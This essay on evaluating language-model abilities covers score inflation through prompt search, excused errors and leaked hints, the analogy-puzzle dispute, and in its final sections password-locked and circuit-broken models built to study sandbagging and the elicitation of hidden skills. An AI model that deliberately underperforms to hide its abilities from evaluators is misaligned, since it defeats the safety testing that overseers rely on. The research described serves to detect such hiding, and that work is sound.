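Prompts are harder to deal with because they don't change the weights. A model that copies the answer from its prompt uses an ability to read that it had before the test and keeps throughout. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) describes a similar gap in Lewis's repair, using Lewis's own example. A styrofoam dish makes a distinctive sound when struck, and a man who hates styrofoam hears it and tears the dish apart. The dish would break if struck, and its own structure would help to cause this, but it isn't fragile in the ordinary sense. Philosophers call the man a mimicker, and a prompt that contains the answer can mimic an ability in the same way. A confusing prompt can instead mask an ability, like packing material that stops a fragile glass from breaking,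 which philosophers call a masker.

Lewis answers that fragile things break through a direct and standard process, which doesn't include someone tearing up a dish because they hate styrofoam. An evaluator who uses this answer has to say which processes count as direct and standard for a language model, which is much less clear than it is for glass.

Sungho Choi and Lars Gundersen defend the simple definition by specifying the conditions more precisely. In their view, a glass in packing material is disposed to break when struck without the packing, not simply when struck. Similarly, we could say the boy can double a square when Socrates leads him through it. That is true, but it won't help someone who wants to know whether the boy can lay out a courtyard on his own.

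### Three ways to raise a guesser's score

Evaluators more often treat whichever conditions gave the best score as "ideal" than deliberately teach a model during a test. Even a model that is only guessing will, by chance, score better under some conditions than others.

The simplest way to raise it is selection, as when the coin-tossing model looked capable because the evaluator reported only its best prompt. A larger search can do the same on a test twice as long. On 20 true/false questions, the coin-tosser's chance of getting 17 or more right is 1,351 in 1,048,576, or about 1 in 776. With 1,000 prompts, the chance that at least one reaches 17 is

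1 − (1 − 1/776)^1000 ≈ 0.72

So the coin-tosser has about a 72 per cent chance of appearing to know at least 85 per cent of the material, although we should expect it to get only 10 of 20 new questions right with the same prompt.

Luck matters less on a longer test. With 100 questions, the best of 1,000 prompts would typically score about 66, well short of 85. Real models also tend to answer similar prompts similarly, so 1,000 prompts may amount to far fewer independent chances. But an optimiser that adjusts the prompt after each score can do much better than a random search.

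Excusing mistakes can also make a guesser look knowledgeable. On 100 questions with four options each, a guesser will get about 25 right. Suppose the evaluator then excuses 60 of the 75 mistakes because of an ambiguous word, an awkward format or a side task unrelated to the subject. With those 60 questions removed, the guesser has 25 right out of 40, or 62.5 per cent. Each excuse may be reasonable, but the evaluator didn't look for the same faults in the 25 questions the model got right. Such faults don't affect a guesser's chance of being right, so we should expect about 80 per cent of those questions to have them too. Removing those as well leaves 5 right out of 20, or 25 per cent, the score expected from guessing.

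The third way is leakage, where the prompt or a hint carries the answer. Socrates never told the boy that the side was 2.83 feet, but he let him see that four feet and three feet were wrong. Suppose an evaluator using four-option questions asks "Are you sure?" after every wrong answer and never after a right one. A guesser that responds by choosing an option it hasn't tried will get 25 per cent right at first, 50 per cent with one retry, 75 per cent with two and 100 per cent with three. In the transcript, every answer would still come from the model, just as Meno agreed that the boy's opinions were all his own.

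### From "ideal" to "fair" conditions

Millière and Rathkopf changed their definition of competence in response to part of this problem. In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (2024), they wanted to apply the distinction between competence and performance to language models without assuming that models have knowledge in the human sense. They defined competence as a system's computational capacity to meet some standard of success "under ideal conditions". In the version published in *Computational Linguistics* (2026), they wrote "under fair testing conditions" instead. In a new footnote, they explain that they want to exclude ideal conditions in which a system gets lucky, for instance because the right answers are very common tokens.

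Suppose a test has 20 questions that each offer two words, and a model always picks the more common one. If the more common word is right in 17 questions, the model scores 17 without knowing anything about the subject. If the evaluator rewrites the test so that the more common word is right in only half the questions, the score falls to 10. A search through many prompts could also make a guessing model appear to know the subject, but here the luck comes from the choice of questions.

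The footnote goes on to describe fair conditions as those in which the mechanisms for the core competence can work without impediment from auxiliary factors, meaning causes of failure that aren't part of the ability. This covers obstacles but not help, such as a hint that contains the answer. The hint impedes nothing, and a model that copies it doesn't succeed by luck. Millière and Rathkopf would probably exclude this case on other grounds. They deny, for example, that a model with a huge table of memorised sums would be competent at addition, because it couldn't apply the table to new sums. But it would be clearer to define fair conditions as ones that neither obstruct the ability nor substitute for it.

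The published version also changes how the paper describes the bias it warns against, which makes it easier to excuse a model's failures. In the earlier version, the biased evaluator assumes that failures *always* show a lack of competence, an assumption hardly anyone would defend. In the published version, the evaluator overlooks the "persistent possibility" that something else caused them. That possibility remains after any number of failures, so a determined defender of a model could always appeal to it.

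Millière and Rathkopf emphasise this because they think researchers are quick to doubt language models' successes but rarely ask whether something other than incompetence explains their failures. That may well be true of much of the field. Still, we should excuse a failure only when there is evidence that an obstacle caused it, because we could point to a possible obstacle just as easily if the model were guessing.

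### Testing the procedure on a known guesser

Held-out questions are the standard remedy for selection, but a small set can mislead. We should expect a model that can answer 70 per cent of such questions to get 14 out of 20 right, but a model that guesses by coin toss has about a 6 per cent chance of getting at least that many. Reusing the set increases the risk. If the evaluator tries ten prompts on the same 20 held-out questions and reports only the best result, the guessing model's chance of reaching 14 rises to about 45 per cent.

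Fresh questions also do nothing about excuses or leakage if the evaluator changes nothing else. To deal with excuses, the evaluator can write the rule for excusing answers before seeing them and apply it to right and wrong answers alike. Harding and Sharadin's five-step protocol does this when it discards every output that wasn't an attempt at the task. But a rule applied to every answer can still favour the model. If the rule is to drop any answer with a confused explanation, reviewers will probably read an explanation more kindly when they can see that it ends in the right answer, so they will drop more of the wrong ones. Hiding the final answers from them would help, although an expert may still be able to tell where an explanation is heading. A rule written in advance may also miss real faults, such as a misprint in the answer key, and then the evaluator must either keep a bad question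 or change the rule after seeing the results.

The most general check is to put a known guesser through the whole procedure, with the same search for prompts, the same excuses and the same hints. Whatever score it reaches is one the procedure can produce without the ability. If we assume that a model always answers the questions it knows and otherwise does as well as the guesser, we can estimate how much it knows:

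share known = (model's score − guesser's score) / (1 − guesser's score)

Applied to the evaluator who asks "Are you sure?", the formula gives these results for a model that scores 90 per cent:

| Retries allowed after a wrong answer | Guesser's score | Estimated share the model knows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 87% |
| One | 50% | 80% |
| Two | 75% | 60% |

With three retries the guesser scores 100 per cent, and the test can no longer tell us anything about what a model knows.

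This control depends on choosing a suitable guesser. A program that picks options at random can't use a hint such as "it is named after a French chemist", so its score would stay at 25 per cent and the hint would look harmless. A better guesser would read and follow instructions as well as the model under test but lack only the ability being tested. Such a model is hard to find, and being certain that it lacks the ability is even harder.

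Another option is to keep the model and change the questions. An evaluator could invent a set of rivers, write four possible lengths for each, and mark one at random as correct. Even a very capable model can only guess these answers. If the usual procedure raises its score on the invented rivers to 60 per cent, a score of 60 per cent on real rivers is no evidence that it knows their lengths. Control tasks for probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activations, are based on a similar idea. The method suits questions of fact better than skills such as addition, where the question contains everything needed to work out the answer.

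The people running the control should also not know which results come from the guesser. If they know, they may stop searching for prompts sooner or excuse fewer of its mistakes, which would make the procedure look stricter than it was for the real model.

### When a generous test is the right one

A generous test can make sense when missing a dangerous ability would be much worse than overstating it, provided that the evaluator treats passes and failures differently. Suppose a model with the ability fails the test only 1 per cent of the time, while a model without it passes half the time. If the evaluator starts out 50 per cent confident that the model has the ability, a failure lowers that to about 2 per cent, but a pass raises it only to about 66 per cent. The test is therefore much better at ruling the ability out than at establishing it. A developer could reasonably rely on a failure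 when deciding to release the model, and treat a pass as a reason for caution and a stricter test.

The abilities of the people who might misuse the model also matter. Harding and Sharadin distinguish what a model can do from what a user can do with it. They note that inexperienced programmers might be able to create malware using a model that couldn't create it on its own. A test of what users can do with a model should include some of the help that would invalidate a test of the model itself, because real users would supply that help.

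Selecting from many attempts is an example. Someone who wants working malware can ask the same model repeatedly and keep whatever runs, so a rare success may be a real danger even if it was largely luck. But this requires a way to recognise success. Someone who asks for a recipe and can't tell a good one from a bad one gains much less from a thousand attempts, even if one of them is correct.

If a chemistry expert wrote the hints that led a model to the right answer, the result shows what such an expert could get from the model, but not that an amateur could get the same, since the amateur may not know enough to write the hints. In the *Meno*, only someone who already knew about the diagonal could have asked the boy the questions that Socrates asked.

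## Grammar judgements and letter puzzles, and which difficulties may be removed

An examiner can read a maths problem aloud to a pupil with poor eyesight without doing the maths for them, but reading a reading test aloud does the work being tested. When evaluators help a language model, it is harder to tell whether they are removing an obstacle or doing the task for it, because we know much less about the steps a model goes through. Millière and Rathkopf sort the obstacles into three kinds: demands of the task format, too little computation at answering time, and interference between mechanisms inside the model.

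A task demand is extra work that the format of a test requires. If a grammar question asks for the answer "1" or "2", the model has to know the grammar, understand the question and match each sentence to its number. Millière and Rathkopf call such a demand genuine if it lowers performance, and auxiliary if it is conceptually independent of the ability being tested.

A model that has to answer at once may also have too little computation to get the answer right, like a student doing long division in their head. Evaluators often let a model write out its reasoning first (a chain of thought), but this gives it new text to build on as well as more steps. Millière and Rathkopf therefore used an experimental model, built by Jonas Geiping and colleagues, that can repeat an internal stage of calculation many times without writing anything. They gave it a sentence about someone who put glow sticks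 in jars and "had to get larger jars because the ___ were too big". After a few repetitions the model favoured "jars", and after more it favoured the correct answer, "glow sticks". With only two options, the model could have got this one sentence right by luck, but Geiping and colleagues also found that extra repetitions raised its scores on whole benchmarks.

The example of interference comes from modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, where 9 + 5 makes 2. Neel Nanda and colleagues (2022) studied a network that had memorised its training sums and then developed a general method. The memorised answers interfered with its answers to new sums until further training removed the memorisation. The researchers found the general method at work inside the network while its scores were still poor, which is evidence that it had the method before its scores improved. The later scores can't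 show this, because training had changed the weights in between.

### Asking about grammar and measuring it

"Rachelle had bought that chair" is grammatical and "Rachelle had bought that chairs" is not. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, compared two ways of finding out whether a model can tell them apart. One was to show it both sentences, ask which was more grammatically correct, and see whether "1" or "2" was the more probable next token. The other was to ask nothing and compare the probabilities of the sentences themselves. A language model gives every text a probability, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before:

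P(sentence) = P(token 1) × P(token 2 | token 1) × P(token 3 | tokens 1 and 2) × …

The model passes if the grammatical sentence gets the higher number.

Hu and Frank tested 13 openly available models with between 1 billion and 70 billion weights, none of them fine-tuned. They drew 650 sentence pairs from BLiMP, a standard collection, and added a second set from earlier research. They asked each question with the two sentences in both orders, so a model that always answers "1" scores exactly 50 per cent.

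Comparing probabilities generally gave higher scores than asking the models directly. The models from two of the five families, Pythia and OLMo, did hardly better than chance when asked directly, so an evaluator who used only that method would have concluded that they knew no grammar.

Hu and Frank also predicted that the gap between the methods would be wider for weaker models, because awkward tasks hide more of what younger children know. The evidence for this is weak in grammar, where the p-value was 0.046, just under the conventional limit of 0.05. It is stronger for predicting the last word of a passage, where they compared asking the model for the word with measuring the probability the model gave it. They tested one model at ten points in its training, and the probability it gave the right word levelled off early at a high value, while its answers when asked for the word improved more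 slowly.

Measuring probabilities could also overstate a model's grammatical ability. If "chair" is more common than "chairs", a program that always picks the more common word will choose the right sentence about Rachelle without applying any rule of grammar. Matched pairs are meant to control for word choice and length, and running such a program on all 650 pairs would show how well they do so.

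Another of Hu and Frank's comparisons shows more clearly how an easier format can make a model look better than it is. One of their questions says that a chair and a coat cost $13 together and that the chair costs $10 more than the coat, then asks for the price of the coat. The tempting answer is $3 and the right one is $1.50. Hu and Frank either let the model write its own answer or compared the probabilities it gave to those two. On questions like this, small models gave the right answer a slightly higher probability than the tempting one, but gave much higher probabilities to odd answers that were neither. The two-option format makes such a model seem to have avoided the tempting mistake, when it was unlikely to give either answer.

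A model that guessed at random would score 50 per cent when given two options and close to zero when producing the price itself, so it would show a large gap without any hidden ability. In the grammar test, random guessing would score 50 per cent under both methods, so the gap there is much better evidence of hidden knowledge.

Whether the question about grammar is an auxiliary demand depends on what the evaluator wants to know. A publisher looking for a proofreader can't leave it out, because a proofreader has to answer such questions.

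### Practice for people and none for models

Comparisons between people and models are misleading when only one side gets help. Yair Lakretz and colleagues (2022) tested both on sentences with nested clauses, where a verb has to agree with a distant noun. In "The clerks that the mayor hires arrive late", "arrive" agrees with "clerks", not the nearer "mayor". People did better than the models, but Andrew Lampinen (2024) pointed out that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models were given only the sentences.

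Lampinen added a few examples to the models' prompts to make up for this. According to Millière and Rathkopf, the models then did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than people had been given.

The models may have learned something from the examples, as the people may have from their training, so the comparison is fairer than before. It is less clear what we can infer from the result about the models' ability before they saw the examples. An evaluator could check by using examples that show the format of the task but contain no nested clauses. If scores still rose, it would be unlikely that the examples had taught the models to handle nested clauses.

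### The letter puzzles

Douglas Hofstadter devised letter puzzles to study analogy, which here means seeing how two strings are related and applying that relation to a new one. For example, if abcd changes to abce, what should ijkl change to? Most people say ijkm. *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Webb, Holyoak and Lu, 2022) compares GPT-3, an OpenAI model, with people on several kinds of analogy problem. GPT-3 matched or surpassed people in most settings, and it beat the average of 57 university students on most types of letter puzzle.

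But the alphabet appears in order all over the web, so GPT-3 may have relied on having seen similar sequences. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) proposed checking for this by changing one of a task's usual assumptions, such as doing arithmetic in base 9 instead of base 10. A general method should work about as well on the changed task. GPT-4 and several other models mostly did better than chance on such tasks but worse than on the ordinary versions.

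Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, applied this idea to the letter puzzles. They moved 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters within the alphabet, or replaced the letters with symbols, and printed the new alphabet above each puzzle. On the simplest puzzles, averaged over all alphabets including the ordinary one, people got 75 per cent right, GPT-3 49 per cent and GPT-4 45 per cent. People did about as well with the altered alphabets as with the ordinary one, while the models' scores fell sharply. On harder puzzles people struggled too, and the gap between people and models was much smaller.

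Lewis and Mitchell also looked for obstacles. They tried three prompts and kept the one that worked best. They checked that the models understood the new alphabets by asking for the letter before or after a given one. GPT-4 always named the next letter correctly, and it named the previous letter correctly 97 per cent of the time where the shuffle had moved letters.

They found a similar drop in a puzzle without an alphabet, where the solver fills in the missing entry in a grid of digits. Moving the gap from the bottom right corner to a random place cut GPT-4's score from 81 to 48 per cent, while people's scores stayed about the same. GPT-4 correctly identified the gap in all nine positions the researchers checked. Trouble with shuffled alphabets can't explain this drop, but moving the gap may have added some other difficulty, since a model can fill a gap at the end by continuing the text.

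### What the code tool did

Webb's group replied that the shuffled puzzles require the solver to count positions in a list, which language models do badly. In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025) gave shuffled puzzles to a version of GPT-4 that could write and run programs. Plain GPT-4 got 21.7 per cent right. With the code tool, its accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from people's.

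One of their puzzles uses an alphabet that begins x y l k w b f z t. In it, q a h v becomes q a h m, and the solver has to change k w b f in the same way. GPT-4 wrote a short program to look up each letter's position, counting from zero:

| | Letters | Positions |
|---|---|---|
| Given string | q a h v | 12, 13, 14, 15 |
| Changed string | q a h m | 12, 13, 14, 17 |
| New string | k w b f | 3, 4, 5, 6 |
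| Answer | k w b t | 3, 4, 5, 8 |

Nobody had told GPT-4 to use code or that the letters' positions mattered. It looked up the positions, found that the last letter's had increased by two, and applied the same change to the new string.

The version with the tool scored 22.5 per cent when told not to run code, so the improvement came from the code. Plain GPT-4 did slightly better when allowed to reason in writing, but still did worse than people. When asked how far apart two letters were, for distances from −2 to 2, GPT-4 was right only 10.8 per cent of the time, below the 20 per cent expected from guessing at random among those five numbers.

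Lewis and Mitchell argue that a solver needs only to understand what it means for one letter to follow another in the alphabet provided, and they reject the idea that the puzzles require counting. They changed the alphabet to test that understanding. Hofstadter and Mitchell had designed these puzzles to avoid arithmetic on letters.

Both sets of checks can be right, because naming the letter after v is a different task from noticing that m comes two places after v. GPT-4 seems to have been good at the first and bad at the second. This helps Webb's group explain why GPT-4 failed, but it also weakens their claim that the difficulty was irrelevant, since noticing how two letters are related is a large part of seeing the analogy.

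In a preprint of the same paper, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) listed GPT-4's errors with the code tool. Working back from those errors, with ten puzzles of each type at each step size, gives these results:

| Change to the string | Correct, steps of one | Correct, steps of two | Wrong answers that fit another valid rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the next letter | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 0 of 9 |
| Move the last letter forward | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 0 of 1 |
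| Move the first letter back | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 0 of 4 |
| Remove a repeated letter | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 1 of 2 |
| Replace a letter that is out of place | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 16 of 20 |
| Sort the letters | 3 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 6 of 14 |

GPT-4 got 70 of the 120 right, or 58 per cent, with a margin of error of about nine points. A sample this small could hide a moderate difference between GPT-4 and people.

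GPT-4's nine failures to add a letter two steps on support the counting explanation. In those puzzles, it hadn't used code to find the size of the step and wrongly assumed the step was one. It had used code for this in the puzzle it got right.

GPT-4 scores poorly in the bottom two rows, but some of the answers marked wrong are reasonable. Suppose that, in the ordinary alphabet, adcbe becomes abcde and the solver has to change mjkli in the same way. Sorting the letters gives ijklm, which counts as correct, but swapping the second and fourth letters gives mlkji, which also fits the example. Accepting every answer based on a valid rule would raise GPT-4's total to 93 of 120, or 78 per cent. People's scores would rise too, since 39 per cent of the human errors in Lewis and Mitchell's data followed a valid rule.

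### Giving the same help to a system without the ability

Evaluators should say beforehand which steps belong to the ability, so that they can determine whether the tool removed an irrelevant difficulty or did part of the task. For the letter puzzles, they might include seeing how two strings are related and applying that relation to another string, but exclude finding a letter in the printed alphabet. The tool should then perform only the excluded steps.

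By this division, using the tool in the k w b f puzzle was acceptable, because the program found the letters' positions and GPT-4 identified the relation between them. But turning letters into numbers also makes the relation much easier to see, so the evaluator has to check how well a system that can't make analogies would do with the same help.

As a first check, a very simple program can turn letters into positions, subtract the given string from the changed one, and add the differences to the new string. For the puzzle above, the differences are 0, 0, 0 and 2, which gives the right answer. The program would solve every puzzle that moves the first letter back or the last letter forward, while GPT-4 with code solved 35 of 40. Success on these puzzles is therefore weak evidence of reasoning by analogy once the letters have been converted to numbers.

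The same program fails when the changed string is longer or shorter than the given one, and it usually fails when the letter to replace or the letters to sort are in different places in the new string. Those puzzles are a better test of GPT-4's ability to make analogies. GPT-4 did well at removing repeated letters and at adding the next letter in steps of one, but badly at the rest. Removing a repeated letter doesn't depend on the order of the alphabet, so counting shouldn't have been an obstacle there.

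Webb's group could fairly object that somebody had to realise that subtraction would work and write the program, whereas GPT-4 worked this out for itself. In the journal version, they argue that turning an unfamiliar problem into a familiar one is part of how people use analogy. A closer control would be a weaker model that can write code but fails the letter puzzles even in the ordinary alphabet. If the tool raised the weaker model's score on the shuffled puzzles as much as it raised GPT-4's, the tool would account for most of GPT-4's improvement. If only GPT-4 improved, Webb's group would have a much stronger case.

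An evaluator could also usefully test GPT-4 with less assistance, by printing a number beside each letter of the shuffled alphabet and providing no code tool. If looking up positions was the only obstacle, the numbers should improve GPT-4's performance nearly as much as the tool did.

The results so far support a narrower claim than either side makes, which is that GPT-4 with a code tool could often find the relation between shuffled strings and choose a sensible way to look for it. Without the tool, GPT-4 usually couldn't, and it is unclear whether the ability it lacked is separate from analogical reasoning.

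### The charge of anthropocentric bias

Millière and Rathkopf discuss this dispute as an example of anthropocentric bias, their term for the unjustified use of human standards to judge models. One form, auxiliary oversight, is overlooking obstacles that are trivial for people but serious for a model. For example, people can glance back at the printed alphabet, while GPT-4 has trouble keeping count without a tool. Another form, mechanistic chauvinism, is denying that a model has an ability because it succeeds in a different way from people. They argue that an unusual method of addition is still addition if it works in general. They accept that research has to start from human abilities, but not that a model must do things the way people do.

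The charge of auxiliary oversight doesn't fit Lewis and Mitchell very well, since they tried several prompts and tested whether the models understood the alphabets. Their complaint that arithmetic violates the spirit of the puzzles is closer to mechanistic chauvinism, because it would apply whether or not arithmetic works. But they also point out that GPT-4's code was less successful at sorting and at replacing letters, which is a fair objection by Millière and Rathkopf's standard of generality.

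Millière and Rathkopf also test whether a difficulty is part of the ability by asking whether the cause of the failure lies in the parts of the system that explain its successes. If GPT-4 solves ordinary letter puzzles without counting positions, because it has memorized the alphabet, then counting would be an auxiliary difficulty, as Webb's group claims. But GPT-4's successes would then depend on knowing the usual alphabet, as Lewis and Mitchell suspected.

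### Later models and later tests

The models in this dispute are now several generations old, so their scores are weak evidence of what the best current models can do. De Varda, Saponaro and Marelli (2025) replicated the original study under the same title, *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, giving its letter and digit problems to the open-weight model Mixtral-8x7B. They confirmed the original effects on the digit grids. But they reused the same letter puzzles, so their replication doesn't show whether a newer model can solve puzzles that use a shuffled alphabet.

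Research on models' internals may eventually help distinguish performance errors from missing abilities. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* describes parts of language models that turn tokens into abstract variables based on how the tokens are related, and other parts that continue patterns in those variables. A wrong answer to a shuffled puzzle would look like a performance error if these parts had represented the relation correctly. If they hadn't represented it, the case for a missing ability would be stronger.

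Evaluators can get some of the same information by asking for the rule as well as the answer. Mitchell describes such a test in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, which is based on her 2025 lecture at a machine-learning conference. Her group gave people and three newer models, including OpenAI's o3, puzzles in which a coloured grid changes according to a hidden rule. The models received the colours as numbers. When they produced the right grid, they stated the intended rule only about 70 per cent of the time, compared with about 90 per cent for people. In one puzzle about horizontal and vertical shapes, Google's Gemini based its rule on numerical properties of the colour codes, which were unrelated to the intended concept.

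When the models received pictures instead of numbers, they did much worse overall. They sometimes still stated the intended rule but produced the wrong grid, for example because they misjudged its size. Scoring only the grids would have hidden both their understanding of those puzzles and the unintended rules behind some of their correct answers.

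## Password-locked models, and whether training reveals a skill or teaches it

Nobody could settle how much of GPT-4's success on the shuffled letter puzzles came from the code tool, because nobody knew beforehand how good GPT-4 was at analogies. Researchers who study elicitation can avoid this problem by hiding a skill in a model themselves. They train the model to do well when the prompt contains a set password and badly when it doesn't. The score with the password shows what the model can do, so they can grade an elicitation method by how close it brings the model to that score without the password.

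Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) introduced password-locked models in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. A password-locked model is a model organism, which is a model that researchers give a known flaw so they can test methods for finding it. The team built artificial cases because evaluators know of only a few natural ones, such as language models giving worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated.

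### Making a lock and opening it with examples

Greenblatt and colleagues say a model has a skill if it shows the skill under a "reasonable" prompt, which is one that doesn't supply the skill. When the skill is translating French words, asking the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but giving it a French–English dictionary is not. A password is also reasonable, because a short string of characters contains no information about programming or mathematics.

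To hide a coding skill, the researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company DeepSeek on problems paired with good solutions when the password was present and poor ones when it was absent. The poor solutions came from Pythia-1B, a much smaller model. After training, the model wrote good code when it saw the password and imitated Pythia when it didn't. The researchers made similar locks for competition mathematics, for explaining mistakes in code, and for MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

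They then tried to unlock each model without the password by fine-tuning it on correct answers and testing it on held-out problems. When the task required a long answer, a single example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. MMLU took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer gives the model much less to learn from than a worked solution.

The quality of the examples mattered more than their number. When the examples came from Llama-7B, a weaker model that often made mistakes, the locked models scored higher than Llama-7B but often far lower than they did with the password. More examples of the same quality didn't close the gap. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that the same problem weakens some real evaluations. For instance, Anthropic tested Claude 3 for dangerous skills by fine-tuning it on answers from an earlier Claude, and this method could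 miss any skill the earlier model lacked.

Training on correct examples sometimes failed to restore the model's full performance. On the task of explaining mistakes in code, training on reference explanations never brought the model up to its score with the password, probably because it couldn't imitate their style well. Training on answers from the strong model it had originally learned to imitate brought it very close to that score.

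Examples from one subject often unlocked others. Training on one branch of mathematics restored performance on all of them, and training on some MMLU subjects restored much of the performance on the rest, even when each subject had its own password. But examples from a subject that wasn't locked didn't help much.

### Opening a lock with rewards

Evaluators can't always write correct examples, especially if a model is better at the task than they are, but they may still be able to recognise a correct answer, for instance by running a program to see if it works. Greenblatt and colleagues therefore also tried reinforcement learning, which trains a model on scores for its own answers. In one version, the locked model wrote 640 solutions, the researchers trained it on the best 64, and they repeated this for 50 rounds.

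This recovered most of the hidden performance on the two coding tasks, but only if the locked model already succeeded some of the time. If one solution in a hundred is correct, a batch of 640 will almost certainly contain some correct ones, but if only one in ten thousand is, the chance falls to about 6 per cent and the training usually has nothing to reward. The mathematics model had this problem because it was imitating Pythia-1B, which is very bad at mathematics. A model locked to output random tokens never improved.

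### A harder lock and a ranking of methods

In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Felix Hofstätter and colleagues used locked models to compare elicitation methods. They also built a tougher kind, the circuit-broken model, by further training a password-locked model to push its internal activations away from their normal pattern when the password is absent. This training disrupts the calculations that lead to the output, whereas an ordinary lock only has to change the output itself.

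They tested the models on programming and on WMDP, multiple-choice questions about knowledge relevant to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. Fine-tuning worked best. Prompting also worked fairly well on the multiple-choice questions, particularly when they combined solved examples with a prefill (writing the first words of the model's answer for it). Only further training brought out the circuit-broken models' programming skill. Activation steering, which changes a model's activations as it runs but not its weights, did badly throughout.

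### Setting a coordinate instead of nudging it

Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, argue that steering failed because researchers had done it in the wrong way. Steering usually adds the same push to the activations whatever their current values. Reference-grafting instead replaces one coordinate with the value it has when the model answers honestly:

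h′ = h − (h · v)v + tv

Here *h* is the list of activations at one layer of the model, and *v* is a direction of length one, found by subtracting the average activations without the password from the average with it. The product *h* · *v* is the current coordinate along that direction, and *t* is the honest value that replaces it. The part of *h* at right angles to *v* stays the same. Le and colleagues made this replacement at five layers, after searching for those where it best reproduced the honest model's answers.

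In the smallest model the researchers tested, the coordinate averaged −28 when the model was locked and +68 when it was unlocked. As they raised the coordinate, accuracy stayed low, rose steeply around +31 (about 61 per cent of the distance from the locked to the unlocked average), and then levelled off. Deleting the signal sets the coordinate to zero, only 29 per cent of the distance, which explains why deletion recovered about a third of the hidden performance on average. A small increase in the coordinate can also fail because it stops short of the steep rise.

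They measured success as the share of the gap that a method closed:

recovery = (score after elicitation − locked score) / (score with password − locked score)

Grafting recovered 94 to 101 per cent of the gap on eleven locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights, about as much as fine-tuning did. These included a Gemma-2-9B model that the researchers had locked themselves, on which grafting recovered 99 per cent. It recovered only 44 per cent on a Gemma-2-9B model that Hofstätter's group had locked and released, although it did well on that group's two Mistral models. The result therefore seems to depend on how the lock was built as well as on the underlying model.

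Grafting mostly failed on circuit-broken models. On those that Le and colleagues built, it recovered −11 per cent, meaning the models did slightly worse than before. Even fine-tuning recovered at most 19 per cent. The models still had the skill, since they did nearly as well as ever with the password, and removing the added weights restored the ordinary lock.

On Hofstätter's released circuit-broken model, grafting seemed to recover 89 per cent when scored by comparing the probabilities of the answer letters. When the model had to write freely, much of its text was incoherent, and counting only coherent answers cut the recovery to 35 per cent. The letter-based score therefore greatly overstated how much usable skill grafting had restored.

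Le and colleagues obtained the honest value by running the locked model with its password, which an evaluator looking for a hidden skill wouldn't have. When they estimated the direction without the password, on school-science questions, and applied it to WMDP, recovery fell to about 28 per cent.

### Finding the right parts without the password

In *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) studied attention heads, the parts of a language model that carry information from one token to another. They treated two heads as connected if their outputs varied together across many questions, and they sorted the heads into groups. They then compared the connections when a model answered honestly and when its prompt told it to answer badly. In all four models, connections within the groups were weaker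 when the prompt told the model to answer badly. The researchers then switched off the heads that had lost the most connections.

On Mistral-24B, switching off the selected heads raised the MMLU score under the prompt to answer badly from about 24 per cent to 53 per cent. Switching off the same number of random heads left it at about 22 per cent, so the choice of heads mattered. In a stronger version, the researchers also trained a few new numbers at each selected head on four correct examples, and the score rose to 71 per cent. The same training at random heads still reached 55 per cent. That is more than half of the improvement, which suggests that much of the gain came from the training itself.

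For models with a lock in their weights, Niyigaba and colleagues couldn't compare an honest prompt with a dishonest one. They used a prefilled answer as a stand-in for honest behaviour, reasoning that an evaluator who already had the password would have no need for elicitation. They then compared several methods on Hofstätter's two kinds of lock, each applied to two Mistral models. Their accuracy figures, in per cent, were:

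| Method | Locked, base | Locked, instruct | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefilled answer | 57.0 | 50.3 | 60.8 | 25.4 |
| Five solved examples in the prompt | 57.8 | 51.4 | 26.8 | 28.1 |
| Fine-tuning (better of two kinds) | 39.2 | 21.5 | 58.4 | 34.0 |
| Training at chosen heads | 52.3 | 51.6 | 57.1 | 39.2 |

On models with ordinary locks, the method beat fine-tuning by a wide margin, but a simple prompt did about as well as the method or better. Just switching off the chosen heads added at most 1.4 points to the scores from prompting. The clearest benefit was on the circuit-broken instruct model, where training at the chosen heads beat every other method.

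Fine-tuning's poor performance here is surprising, because Greenblatt's and Hofstätter's groups had found it so effective. The number of examples may explain part of the difference. Niyigaba and colleagues used four in their main comparison of training methods, whereas Greenblatt's group had needed a few hundred for multiple-choice questions. A ranking of elicitation methods can easily change with the lock, the task and the amount of training.

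### Did the method uncover the skill or supply it?

Password-locked models are good for measuring how often a method misses a skill that is present (the slip rate, in educational testing), but not for measuring how often it creates a skill that was absent (the guess rate). Suppose one method removes the lock, while another ignores it and teaches the skill again from scratch. If both reach the score the model gets with the password, both are credited with 100 per cent recovery, even though only the first revealed a hidden skill.

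*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) defines elicitation as making a model more reliable at behaviour it can already reach, and creation as extending what it can reach. Training on examples or on rewards can do either, so knowing which kind was used isn't enough to tell whether a skill was elicited or created.

The small number of examples is the best-known argument that fine-tuning uncovers skills. One solved problem can't contain the answers to hundreds of held-out problems, and it is hard to believe that anyone could learn to program from it. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, make this idea more precise by measuring how much a model absorbs from its training data. Before the model trains on each answer, they record how surprising it finds that answer, measured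 in bits. An answer to which the model gives a probability of one in four costs 2 bits, and one it is certain of costs none. The amount absorbed is:

total bits for the *n* training answers − *n* × (average bits for a new answer after training)

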